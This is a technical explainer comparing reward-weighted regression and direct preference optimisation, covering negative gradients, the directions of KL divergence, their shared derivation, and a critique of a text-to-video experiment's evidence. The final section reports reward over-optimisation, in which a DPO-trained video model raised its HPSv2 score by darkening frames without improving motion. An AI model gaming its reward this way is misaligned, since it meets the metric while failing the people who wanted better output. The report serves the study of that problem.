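# Reward-weighted regression and direct preference optimisation as fine-tuning objectives: negative gradients and the direction of KL regularisation

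## Background: learning from good and bad samples

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are methods for fine-tuning generative models. Fine-tuning continues the training of a model that already produces text, images or video, so that more of its output is what people want. RWR trains the model to imitate its better outputs more strongly than its worse ones. DPO widens the gap in likelihood between the better and worse output in each pair. In some experiments DPO performs better than RWR on prompts absent from training, and researchers disagree on why.

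### Models, likelihoods and rewards

Given a prompt x, a generative model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y and generates a response by sampling from this distribution. A language model builds each response from tokens (words or pieces of words), so the probability of a response is a product of one probability per token and is usually tiny. Researchers therefore work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which turns the product into a sum. A response with probability 0.01 has a log-likelihood of about −4.6.

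These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Training adjusts the parameters in small gradient steps to reduce a quantity called the loss. Each step moves them in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, raising the probability of one response lowers the total probability of the others. The same parameters are used for every prompt and response, so a step that changes the probability of one response also shifts the probabilities of responses that were not in the training data.

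A reward r(x, y) is a number that scores a response y to a prompt x. It may come from a person, a program or another model. People often find it easier to compare two responses than to score one. Each comparison produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before this kind of fine-tuning. Many methods penalise the trained model for moving far from the reference model, partly because a learned reward is reliable only on responses like those it was learned from.

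### Supervised fine-tuning, RWR and DPO

The simplest way to use good examples is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the likelihood of given responses and weights them all equally:

SFT loss = −average of log π(y|x)

RWR adds a weight w that depends on the reward and is never negative:

RWR loss = −average of w(r(x, y)) · log π(y|x)

The weight can be the reward itself or, commonly for language models, exp(r/β), where the constant β sets how steeply the weight rises with reward. With β = 1, responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 get weights of 1, 2.7 and 7.4. With β = 0.5, a reward of 2 gets a weight of about 55. A response with zero weight drops out of the loss, so the loss does not directly lower its likelihood. If good responses score 1, bad ones score 0 and the weight equals the reward, then RWR is SFT on the good responses. Both methods make positive-only updates, meaning that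 they raise the likelihood of chosen samples and lower the likelihood of other responses only as a side effect.

RWR comes from robotics. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) wanted a robot arm to learn the motor commands that move its hand along a path, without an accurate physical model of the arm. They judged gradient-based reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) too slow for a robot that learns while it moves, and random search likely to produce commands unsuitable for a real robot. So they generalised an older framework by Dayan and Hinton, in which rewards are made positive and treated as unnormalised probabilities. Their algorithm alternates between converting the rewards of recent movements into weights that sum to one and using those weights to fit the controller to the movements by regression.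 For their type of controller, this regression has an exact solution.

On a simulated three-joint arm, about two hours of real-time training gave motor commands almost identical to the calculated optimum. After about six hours, a simulated seven-joint arm followed its path nearly as well, though its joint commands were further from the optimum. In a one-dimensional example, adjusting the weighting function during learning made convergence four times faster. The derivation uses the weights in place of probabilities, so they cannot be negative, and RWR therefore has no term that directly lowers the probability of bad samples. Peters and Schaal did not compare it with a version that has such a term.

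DPO uses preference pairs in place of scores. Write y⁺ for the preferred response, y⁻ for the dispreferred one and π_ref for the reference model:

DPO loss = −average of log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

Each inner logarithm measures how much the likelihood of one response has changed relative to the reference model. It is zero if the likelihood has not changed and positive if it has risen. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the difference in square brackets grows. A gradient step on this loss contains a term that explicitly lowers the likelihood of y⁻. Researchers call such a term a negative gradient, and neither SFT nor RWR has one.

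However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If training doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, the bracket equals log 4. It also equals log 4 if the probability of y⁺ falls to half its old value and that of y⁻ falls to an eighth. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the preferred response has become less likely than before training and the lost probability has gone to some other output, an effect called likelihood displacement.

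*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler way to train language models on human preferences. Developers had usually fitted a separate reward model to the preference pairs, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score higher under it, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The paper showed that, under a standard assumption about how rewards produce preferences, minimising a single loss on the pairs leads to the same optimal model. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to six billion parameters. On Reddit posts, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as judge, compared with 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm.

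The same experiment included SFT on the preferred summaries alone, which did not improve significantly on the starting model. This suggests that training on the worse summary in each pair may help. But SFT also lacked DPO's comparison with a reference model, so the result cannot isolate the effect of lowering the probability of the worse summaries. The experiment did not include RWR as a baseline. DPO still spread quickly. Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

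### The two directions of KL divergence

The penalty that holds a model near its reference is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(P || Q) = sum over all outcomes y of P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y))

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is an average over outcomes drawn from P, so swapping P and Q can change its value.

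Take a prompt with two equally good answers, A and B. The target distribution gives each a probability of 0.5. The model has drifted towards A and gives it 0.99, leaving 0.01 for B. With natural logarithms, the two divergences are:

KL(target || model) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614

KL(model || target) = 0.99 · log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637

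The first is the forward KL and the second is the reverse KL. The forward KL is large because half of the target's samples are B, which the model almost never produces. If the model never produces B, the forward KL becomes infinite. The reverse KL is barely affected because it averages over the model's own samples, nearly all of which are the good answer A. It never exceeds log 2, about 0.693, however rare B becomes.

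In the opposite case, the target gives a bad answer B a probability of 0.01, but the model still produces it half the time. The forward KL is now 0.637 and the reverse KL is 1.614. If the target gives B zero probability, the reverse KL is infinite, while the forward KL is only 0.693. Forward KL is large when the model misses something the target covers, and reverse KL is large when the model produces something the target makes unlikely. Researchers therefore call forward KL mode-covering (minimising it tends to spread the model over all of the target's likely outputs, or modes) and reverse KL mode-seeking (minimising it can leave the model concentrated on some of them).

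In the two-answer example, a model free to take any probabilities could match the target exactly, making both divergences zero. The direction of the KL affects where training ends up only if something prevents an exact match. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, gives a small example with two yes-or-no variables that always agree. Both are 0 with probability 1/4, and both are 1 with probability 3/4. The approximation has to treat the variables as independent, so it cannot represent their agreement. Minimising the forward KL gives each variable the correct probabilities when considered separately, but assigns a total probability of 3/8 to mismatched pairs. Minimising the reverse KL avoids mismatches by putting all the probability on the case where both are 1, which leaves none for the case where both are 0. Minka concluded that neither approximation is inherently superior,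 and that the choice depends on which properties of the original distribution matter.

That caution also applies to fine-tuning. A model that concentrates on one good answer may score well with a judge who sees one answer at a time but poorly serve a user who wants variety.

*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof that SFT, which maximises the likelihood of example responses, minimises the forward KL from the distribution that produced them. RWR also minimises a forward KL, but from a version of that distribution that the weights have shifted towards high rewards. When the samples come from the reference model and the weights are exp(r/β), this version is the tilted target, which is the reference distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and renormalised. The tilted target is also the ideal solution for DPO, which is derived from an objective with a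 reverse-KL penalty. DPO may not show reverse-KL behaviour in practice, however, because its loss averages over a fixed set of pairs rather than the model's own samples.

### Where the samples come from, and where the test takes place

Offline training uses a fixed dataset. On-policy training repeatedly draws new samples from the current model and learns from those ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the distribution π). As a model changes, a fixed dataset becomes less like what the model would now produce, so an offline method may keep correcting mistakes the model no longer makes and miss new ones. Fresh samples avoid this problem but take more work, because a person or a program must score each new batch.

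Both RWR and DPO can be run on-policy or offline. Peters and Schaal's robots learned on-policy, from movements made by the current controller with some noise added, whereas the original DPO is offline. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) treats on-policy sampling and the negative gradient as separate properties and lists both an offline and an on-policy version of RWR. DPO can also be run on fresh pairs, by sampling several responses from the current model and ranking them with a reward model.

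KL direction and data source are harder to separate. A forward KL averages over samples from the target or the reference, which a fixed dataset can supply, while a reverse KL averages over samples from the model itself, which change during training. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a forward KL penalty for this practical reason. Changing the KL direction therefore often changes the data too, unless the experiment is designed to keep them separate, as in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), which studies models that learn to copy other models.

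The last distinction is between training prompts and held-out prompts. A model can improve on the prompts it trained on without improving on others, so experimenters set some prompts aside to measure generalisation. These may be similar to the training prompts or quite different. Rafailov and colleagues tested both kinds after training on Reddit posts, first with unseen posts and then with news articles, where DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. None of the three losses above contains a term for held-out prompts, so performance on them depends on how changes to the shared parameters carry over. A proof that two methods have the same ideal solution does not show that they will generalise equally well.

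In *Improving Dynamic Object Interactions in Text-to-Video Generation with AI Feedback*, Furuta, Zen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a text-to-video model with both methods and found that DPO generally did better on held-out prompts. They suggested that RWR's lack of a negative gradient and the direction of the KL regularisation might explain this, but argued that neither algorithm is better in principle and that the reward and the data deserve more attention. RWR and DPO also differ in the form of their data, since RWR takes single scored responses and DPO takes pairs. DPO's advantage on held-out prompts could therefore come from the negative gradient, the KL direction or the data.

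## How one objective gives both methods

Furuta and colleagues derive the RWR and DPO losses in different ways from one objective, expected reward minus a KL penalty. The argument that neither method is better in principle rests on this derivation. Both methods have the same ideal policy, but they differ in how they approach it from a finite set of samples.

### The objective and its solution

For a prompt x, the aim is to find the distribution π that maximises

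J(π) = average over y from π of r(x, y) − β · KL(π || π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward. The second penalises distance from the reference model, and β sets how heavily.

Furuta and colleagues derive this objective from probabilistic inference, using a yes-or-no variable for whether an output is optimal and assuming that the probability of "yes" is proportional to exp(r/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the objective similarly for language models. In that paper, the reference model is a prior belief about which responses to give, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior that combines them.

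The solution takes a few lines of algebra, which Lambert writes out in full. The KL divergence is itself an average over the model's samples, so both terms fit inside one average:

J(π) = average over y from π of [ r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ]

Since r equals β · log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · average over y from π of log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) )

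The denominator does not sum to one over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum makes it one:

Z(x) = sum over all y of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π || π\*)

The normaliser Z(x) does not depend on π, so J is largest when the KL term is zero, which happens when π equals the tilted target π\*.

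Take a prompt with three possible responses and β = 0.25:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Tilted target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 7.39 | 1.85 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 54.60 | 2.73 | 0.52 |

The products sum to Z = 5.28, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. The average reward rises from 0.175 under the reference to 0.69 under the target. Subtracting the penalty gives J = 0.42. A model that always answered C would get the full reward of 1, but its KL divergence from the reference would be log 20, or about 3.0, so J would be only 0.25.

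### RWR: fitting the target by weighted likelihood

With three responses the target is easy to compute. A language model has far too many possible responses to sum over, so training has to approach π\* through samples. RWR does this by minimising the forward KL:

KL(π\* || π) = average over π\* of log π\*(y|x) − average over π\* of log π(y|x)

Only the second average depends on the model. It calls for samples from π\*, which nobody has, but samples from the reference model will do if each one carries the weight π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). By the definition of π\*, that ratio is exp(r/β)/Z(x). Minimising the forward KL therefore means minimising

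−average over y from π_ref of [ exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) ] · log π(y|x)

Without Z(x), this is the RWR loss with exponential weights. The weight here is a ratio of two probabilities, so, like the weight in Peters and Schaal's derivation, it can never be negative.

Tajwar and colleagues prove a more general version, their Lemma 6.3, which covers any non-negative weight F(x, y). Let Z_F(x) be the sum over y of π_ref(y|x) · F(x, y), and assume it is positive, meaning that the reference model can produce at least one response with non-zero weight. Define a new distribution π̃(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · F(x, y) / Z_F(x). Substituting Z_F · π̃ for π_ref · F in the weighted loss gives, for each prompt,

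−sum over y of π_ref · F · log π = −Z_F · sum over y of π̃ · log π = Z_F · KL(π̃ || π) + Z_F · H(π̃)

Here H(π̃) is the entropy of π̃, which does not depend on the model. So maximising offline weighted likelihood always fits the model by forward KL to whatever distribution the weights produce, with each prompt x counted in proportion to Z_F(x).

If the weight is 1 for accepted samples and 0 for rejected ones, RWR reduces to SFT on the accepted samples, and π̃ is the reference model restricted to acceptable responses. If a judge accepts B and C in the example above, π̃ gives them probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17. B stays five times as likely as C because a yes-or-no label cannot show that C is better. How far RWR differs from filtered SFT therefore depends on how finely the reward grades the good samples. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) also describes reward-weighted SFT as fitting the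 model to reward-reweighted data.

### DPO: expressing the reward through the model

DPO starts from the same tilted target but uses its formula in reverse. Rafailov and colleagues take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

In the example, the first term is 0.584 for C and −0.416 for A. Adding β · log Z, which is 0.416, recovers their rewards of 1 and 0.

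Z(x) is still unknown at this point. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, removes the need for it. The model assumes that the probability of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), so the subtraction cancels it:

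P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β · log(π\*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β · log(π\*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)) )

The last step is to replace π\* with the trainable model π and choose its parameters to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. The DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of those preferences. The model's implicit reward is r̂(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The cancellation removes no information needed to determine the target. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Enough pairwise comparisons can therefore determine the tilted target without absolute scores, provided the raters behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

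That assumption is demanding. In the example, raters should prefer C to A only 73% of the time, since σ(1) = 0.73. If they always chose C, the tilted target would no longer minimise the loss. The data would imply an infinite difference in reward, and the loss would keep falling as the ratio of A's probability to C's approached zero.

### The two gradients

Write ∇log π(y|x) for the direction in parameter space that raises the log-likelihood of y fastest. Gradient descent on each loss moves the parameters in these directions:

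RWR: average of w(r(x, y)) · ∇log π(y|x)

DPO: average of β · σ(r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺)) · [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

The term −∇log π(y⁻|x) is the negative gradient, which RWR lacks.

DPO's gradient follows from the chain rule. If u is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, the derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u), which weights the gradient of u. The reference model is frozen, so it affects this weight but adds no gradient term.

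At the start of training the model equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5 (before the factor β). The weight shrinks as the winner's implicit reward rises above the loser's, and it approaches 1 if the winner's falls far below. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. In offline RWR the weight depends only on the reward, so a good response gets the same weight whether or not the model has already learned to produce it.

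The DPO weight also shows when the negative gradient stops acting. Suppose the model in the example has reached the tilted target, where the implicit reward of C exceeds that of A by 1. Raters choose C in 73% of comparisons, and each of these pushes C up and A down with weight σ(−1), or 0.27. They choose A in the other 27%, which push the opposite way with weight 0.73, so the two effects cancel. If every rater chose C, there would be no opposing comparisons, and the push would weaken but never reverse.

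RWR can also lower the probability of a bad response. Suppose a model has one adjustable score per response and gets its probabilities by exponentiating and normalising the scores. The average RWR step then changes each score in proportion to π\*(y|x) − π(y|x). For response A, at the start of training, that difference is 0.13 − 0.70 = −0.57, so A becomes less likely. Each sample of A has weight exp(0) = 1 and raises A's score, but the samples of B and C together lower it by more. The case for negative gradients therefore has to be that suppressing bad responses explicitly works better when the samples are few and the prompts share parameters, since RWR can already suppress them.

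### Three meanings of "KL direction"

Furuta and colleagues say RWR uses forward KL regularisation and DPO uses reverse. Their labels refer to the trained model's position in the KL term of the shared objective, which is second for RWR and first for DPO. But "KL direction" can refer to three things: the penalty that shapes the ideal policy, the divergence used to fit the model to that policy, and the distribution the samples come from.

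RWR and DPO use the same direction of KL penalty, despite their labels. In the RWR derivation, Furuta and colleagues first freeze the model and solve for the best distribution near it. The KL term in that step averages over the distribution being solved for and has the frozen model as its second argument, as in J(π) above. The solution has the same exponential form, and it is the same tilted target if the frozen model is the reference. A true forward-KL penalty, β · KL(π_ref || π), would give a different ideal policy.

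The methods differ in how they fit the tilted target π\*. Reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty is a reverse-KL fit, because its objective can be written as J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π || π\*). Tajwar and colleagues and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* both point this out. RWR is a forward-KL fit to the same target.

As in Minka's example, the direction changes the final result only if the model cannot match its target. In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) give a reason to expect a mismatch. A language model builds its response one token at a time, while the tilted target reweights whole responses by their reward. Earlier theoretical work showed that token-by-token models cannot represent every distribution of that kind. The direction can also affect how fast a model moves towards a target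 it can match.

DPO is harder to classify. Ji and colleagues extend its loss from two responses to K responses per prompt, all drawn from the reference model. They use the reward to weight each response instead of choosing a single winner. They prove that the gradient of this loss approaches the gradient of a forward KL as K grows without limit. On that reading, DPO belongs with RWR. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) also treats DPO for image models as a forward-KL method. Tajwar and colleagues instead class DPO as mode-seeking because of where the probability taken from dispreferred responses goes, though they acknowledge that DPO does not minimise the reverse KL.

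In the simplest setting of the K-response loss, which puts β in the reward shares, each response's coefficient is its share under the reward minus its share under the model. The loss therefore explicitly pushes down responses whose share is larger under the model than under the reward. As K grows, the subtracted part averages out to zero, because the average of ∇log π over a model's own distribution is always zero. This leaves the RWR gradient divided by Z(x). A loss can therefore contain explicit push-downs and still be a forward-KL fit, so having a negative gradient is not the same as minimising reverse KL.

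The theorem does not imply that ordinary DPO behaves like RWR. Ordinary DPO trains on two responses and one hard label, so its negative term does not average out. It also scales the log-ratios by β, and the theorem then describes the fit of a blend of the trained model and the reference, not the trained model alone. With two responses, DPO fits the outcome of a comparison. The objective is a forward KL between two sets of preference probabilities, and little follows from this about which way the model errs over the space of whole responses.

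An algorithm can estimate a reverse KL without sampling from the current model, by reweighting samples from elsewhere. Ji and colleagues' method, EXO, makes a reverse-KL fit this way, using responses drawn from the reference model.

The opposite combination also occurs. A training run can report a reverse-KL penalty while its updates follow the gradient of the forward KL, which can mislead. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) analyses an estimator called K3, which the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO uses for its KL penalty. For a token sampled from the current model, let v be its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current model. The estimator is −log v + v − 1, and its average over the model's samples is the reverse KL. But differentiating this formula at the sampled tokens ignores how a change in parameters also changes which tokens the model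 samples, and the average of the resulting gradients is the gradient of the forward KL.

Separating the three meanings gives this comparison:

| | Offline RWR | Offline DPO | Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty behind the ideal policy | Reverse KL to the reference | Reverse KL to the reference | Reverse KL to the reference |
| Fit to the ideal policy | Forward KL | Matches pairwise preferences; forward KL in the many-response limit | Reverse KL |
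| Source of samples | Reference model | Fixed pairs, often from the reference model | Current model |

An experiment that replaces RWR with DPO therefore keeps the same ideal penalty but changes the form of the fit, the negative gradient and the form of the data. It does not replace a forward KL with a reverse KL in any of the three senses.

### Where practice departs from the derivation

The exact versions of RWR and DPO share an ideal policy, but Furuta and colleagues simplify RWR to stabilise training. They drop the normaliser, take all samples from the pre-trained model, and replace the exponential weight with the reward itself. Each change has effects that the derivation does not cover.

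Dropping Z(x) changes how much each prompt counts. With accept-or-reject rewards, Z_F(x) in Lemma 6.3 is the acceptance rate, so if a judge accepts 60 of 100 samples for one prompt and 3 of 100 for another, the first prompt has 20 times the influence on the loss. This imbalance would be harmless if the model could match its target on every prompt. When prompts compete for the same parameters, though, RWR favours the ones that the starting model already handles well. DPO avoids this imbalance because the normaliser cancels within each pair.

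Replacing exp(r/β) with r changes the target. In the three-response example, the exponential weights gave A, B and C target probabilities of 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52. Identity weights give 0, 0.71 and 0.29, so the best response, C, is no longer the most likely. The identity-weighted target also depends on the zero point of the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the exponential target unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in Z(x), but it moves the identity-weighted target to 0.60, 0.32 and 0.09, which is close to the reference.

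In the video experiments, Furuta and colleagues rescaled their metric-based rewards, tried shifts between 0 and 1, and reported the best results. A shift changes RWR's target but not the ranking within a DPO pair. The identity weight also removes β from the RWR loss, while their DPO runs used β = 5,000. The two methods, as run, therefore had different target policies.

Identity weights have their own justification. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts from the expected reward, written as the average of u · r over reference samples, where u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Since u ≥ 1 + log u for any positive u, the expected reward is at least the average of r · (1 + log u) when rewards are non-negative. Only the average of r · log π(y|x) in this bound depends on the model, so RWR with identity weights raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

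The bound is exact when the model equals the reference. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), summarising work by Qin and Springenberg, notes that it loosens as the two diverge. For response C at the tilted target, u is about 10.3 but 1 + log u is 3.3. The argument is also limited as a defence of the equivalence because the bound is on the expected reward alone, without the KL penalty, so it supports a different objective from the one that DPO shares.

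RWR's loss also doesn't contain π_ref, as DPO's does, so the reference model enters only through the samples. Unlimited samples would be enough to keep the model close to the reference. But with a finite set, such as the 128 videos per training prompt that Furuta and colleagues generated, a fully flexible model would minimise the RWR loss by putting all its probability on the positively weighted training samples. *Agent Q* (2024) observes that fine-tuning on filtered samples penalises divergence only implicitly, by limiting the number of training rounds.

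Extra rounds with fresh samples also move the target. If the model fits the tilted target exactly and then becomes the new sampler, the second round multiplies its probabilities by exp(r/β) again. In the example, this raises the probability of C from 0.52 to 0.91 and leaves A with 0.004.

DPO also ties the model to the reference less tightly than its loss suggests. On a finite set of pairs with consistent labels, the loss can keep falling as the gap between winner and loser widens, and it does not fix the probability of responses that appear in no pair. For both methods, minimising the loss on a finite dataset is not guaranteed to produce the tilted target. The result depends on when training stops and how the network generalises.

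Video models require one more approximation. Furuta and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model, which generates a video by removing noise in many small steps. Calculating a video's exact likelihood under such a model takes a lot of compute, so both losses substitute the squared error in predicting the noise added to a training video, with a lower error standing for a higher likelihood. RWR multiplies this error by the reward. DPO compares four errors, for the preferred and dispreferred videos under the trained and reference models. Its negative gradient therefore trains the model to become worse at removing noise from the dispreferred video.

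## The text-to-video experiment behind the claim

Furuta and colleagues tried to make a video model show objects moving and interacting believably. They combined five kinds of reward with RWR and with DPO, and tested each model on its training prompts and on held-out ones. The evidence that DPO does better on the held-out prompts is much stronger in some results than in others.

### The model, the prompts and the labels

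In preliminary tests, open video models such as VideoCrafter and CogVideoX often produced static scenes, so the researchers trained their own model on Something-Something-V2, a collection of about 160,000 captioned clips of people handling everyday objects. The model has about 3 billion parameters. One part, with 1.6 billion, generates 16 very small frames, and the other enlarges them. Fine-tuning changed only the first part. The model is given a caption and an opening frame, and it continues the scene from that frame.

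The prompts cover five kinds of movement that the researchers considered difficult: taking things out of containers, handling several objects, deforming cloth or paper, moving something in a stated direction, and making things fall. Each kind has 24 training prompts and 8 test prompts, or 120 and 40 in total. The two sets are very similar. Their captions follow the same templates, and both published lists include "tearing paper into two pieces" and "pushing calculator from left to right". Although the opening frames may differ, the experiment tests generalisation only to prompts close to those used in training.

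The pre-trained model generated 128 videos for each training prompt, or 15,360 in all. The experiment scored them with five rewards, four of which were automatic metrics. CLIP measures how well an image matches a text, HPSv2 and PickScore predict human preferences between images, and optical flow measures the amount of motion. The fifth reward came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that can interpret video. It received eight frames from each video and labelled the video "accept" or "reject".

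Furuta and colleagues had Gemini judge videos one at a time rather than in pairs because single verdicts did better in a check against real footage. Gemini favoured the real video over a generated one 90.3% of the time when it judged each alone, but only 62.5% of the time when it compared the two directly. The team then built DPO's pairs from the same labelled videos that RWR used, so both methods' feedback came from the same source.

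When Gemini supplied the feedback, RWR trained only on the accepted videos, while DPO also used the rejected ones. An SFT baseline trained on the model's own videos without any reward. Each run lasted 10,000 gradient steps. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 500 steps and reported the best results among the last five.

### What Gemini and the human raters accepted

For the evaluation, each model generated 32 videos per prompt, and the scores are averages over the top eight. Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4o and people served as judges. These are the acceptance rates from Gemini and from people for the models trained on Gemini's verdicts, with the two baselines:

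| Model | Gemini, training prompts | Gemini, test prompts | People, training prompts | People, test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 53.02% | 51.56% | 19.79% | 18.13% |
| SFT | 55.94% | 47.50% | 23.65% | 13.44% |
| RWR | 58.23% | 50.94% | 33.65% | 23.44% |
| DPO | 56.56% | 55.00% | 36.04% | 28.13% |

In Gemini's evaluations, RWR improved most on the training prompts but scored slightly below the pre-trained model on the test prompts. DPO improved on both. Furuta and colleagues call RWR's result overfitting, meaning it learned things about the training prompts that did not carry over to the test prompts.

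Human raters scored RWR more than five points above the pre-trained model on the held-out test prompts, where Gemini's ratings showed no improvement. They also scored DPO above RWR on both sets of prompts, by 4.7 points on the test prompts and 2.4 on the training prompts. With this reward and these judges, DPO's lead is therefore not purely due to better generalisation.

SFT's human rating rose on the training prompts and fell on the test prompts, even though training a model on an unselected sample of its own output should, in principle, leave it unchanged. Some of what looks like overfitting may therefore come from training repeatedly on a limited set of videos, whatever the reward, and this would affect RWR too.

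People were also far stricter than Gemini, accepting fewer than one in five of the pre-trained model's videos, while Gemini accepted about half. Many of the "good" examples in RWR's training data were therefore probably videos that a person would have rejected. Gemini's and people's average ratings had a correlation of 0.746 across 12 of the models but only 0.231 across the 160 prompts, so Gemini was much better at ranking models than at identifying the prompts on which a model did well.

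### How large the gap is compared with chance

Each model generated eight videos for each of 40 test prompts, so every test percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of videos out of 320. Gemini accepted 176 from DPO, 165 from the pre-trained model, 163 from RWR and 152 from SFT. DPO led RWR by 13 videos, and RWR's apparent decline from the pre-trained model was two videos.

If each of 320 videos independently has a roughly even chance of acceptance, the number accepted has a standard deviation of about 9. The difference between two such counts has a standard error of about 13, and DPO's lead is almost exactly that large. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much, in either direction, about three times in ten.

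The videos are not independent either, because some prompts are easier than others. If all eight videos for a prompt passed or failed together, the standard error would be about 36. Both models faced the same prompts, which cancels some of this variation, but we can't tell how much from the published percentages. The human ratings are a little stronger evidence. People accepted 90 test videos from DPO and 75 from RWR, a gap of about 1.4 standard errors under the same assumption of independence. They accepted 58 from the pre-trained model, about three standard errors fewer than from DPO.

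The selection of the top eight videos adds another uncertainty. For a numerical metric, this means keeping the eight highest scores, but a yes-or-no verdict cannot rank 32 videos, and the description of the experiment does not mention another score for doing so. If the verdict was used to pick the eight, a prompt would get full marks whenever at least eight of its 32 videos passed, and a score of 55% would be a poor guide to the chance that any one video is good. Reporting the best of five saved versions also favours lucky results, for both methods.

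One result suggests how noisy the scores are. The highest test score from Gemini, 57.50%, went to an RWR model trained on HPSv2. RWR has no negative gradient, and the model was not trained on Gemini's verdicts. On the training prompts it scored 52.92%, slightly below the pre-trained model. It is hard to see why fine-tuning would help only on prompts the model did not train on, so chance seems the most likely explanation.

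### The pattern across five rewards

The case for DPO looks considerably better when all the rewards are taken together. These are the acceptance rates on the test prompts:

| Reward used in training | RWR, Gemini | DPO, Gemini | RWR, people | DPO, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 45.00% | 54.38% | 12.50% | 23.44% |
| HPSv2 | 57.50% | 51.56% | 21.56% | 25.00% |
| PickScore | 49.69% | 55.31% | 11.56% | 22.50% |
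| Optical flow | 50.00% | 54.06% | 10.00% | 24.06% |
| Gemini's verdict | 50.94% | 55.00% | 23.44% | 28.13% |

People preferred DPO with every reward, and Gemini did with four of the five. The average human ratings are nearly equal on the training prompts, at 28.3% for RWR and 28.0% for DPO, but on the test prompts they are 15.8% for RWR and 24.6% for DPO. This is the experiment's best evidence that DPO generalised better, and it is much harder to attribute to chance than the 13 videos. However, the five comparisons share the same 40 prompts, so they are not independent.

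RWR may have been at a disadvantage with the automatic metrics, however, because its weight was the rescaled reward. The average CLIP score on the training prompts was 1.924 before fine-tuning and 1.931 after RWR. If individual videos differed as little as these averages, they all got nearly the same weight, and RWR was close to SFT without a reward. Its human test ratings with CLIP and PickScore are indeed near SFT's 13.44%. DPO uses only the order of the two videos in a pair, so even a tiny difference in score produces a clear winner and loser.

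With Gemini's verdict, the weight fully separates accepted from rejected videos, and the gap in human ratings is under five points, compared with 11 for CLIP and PickScore and 14 for optical flow. HPSv2 does not fit this account well, since its averages are just as flat and yet RWR did fairly well with it. Still, some of DPO's advantage could come from how each method turned scores into a training signal, rather than from the push-down or the KL direction.

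### Over-optimisation and the second round

Furuta and colleagues report that DPO over-optimised both HPSv2 and PickScore. With longer training on HPSv2, the HPSv2 score kept rising while Gemini accepted fewer and fewer of the videos. The model had learned to darken the frames without improving the movement.

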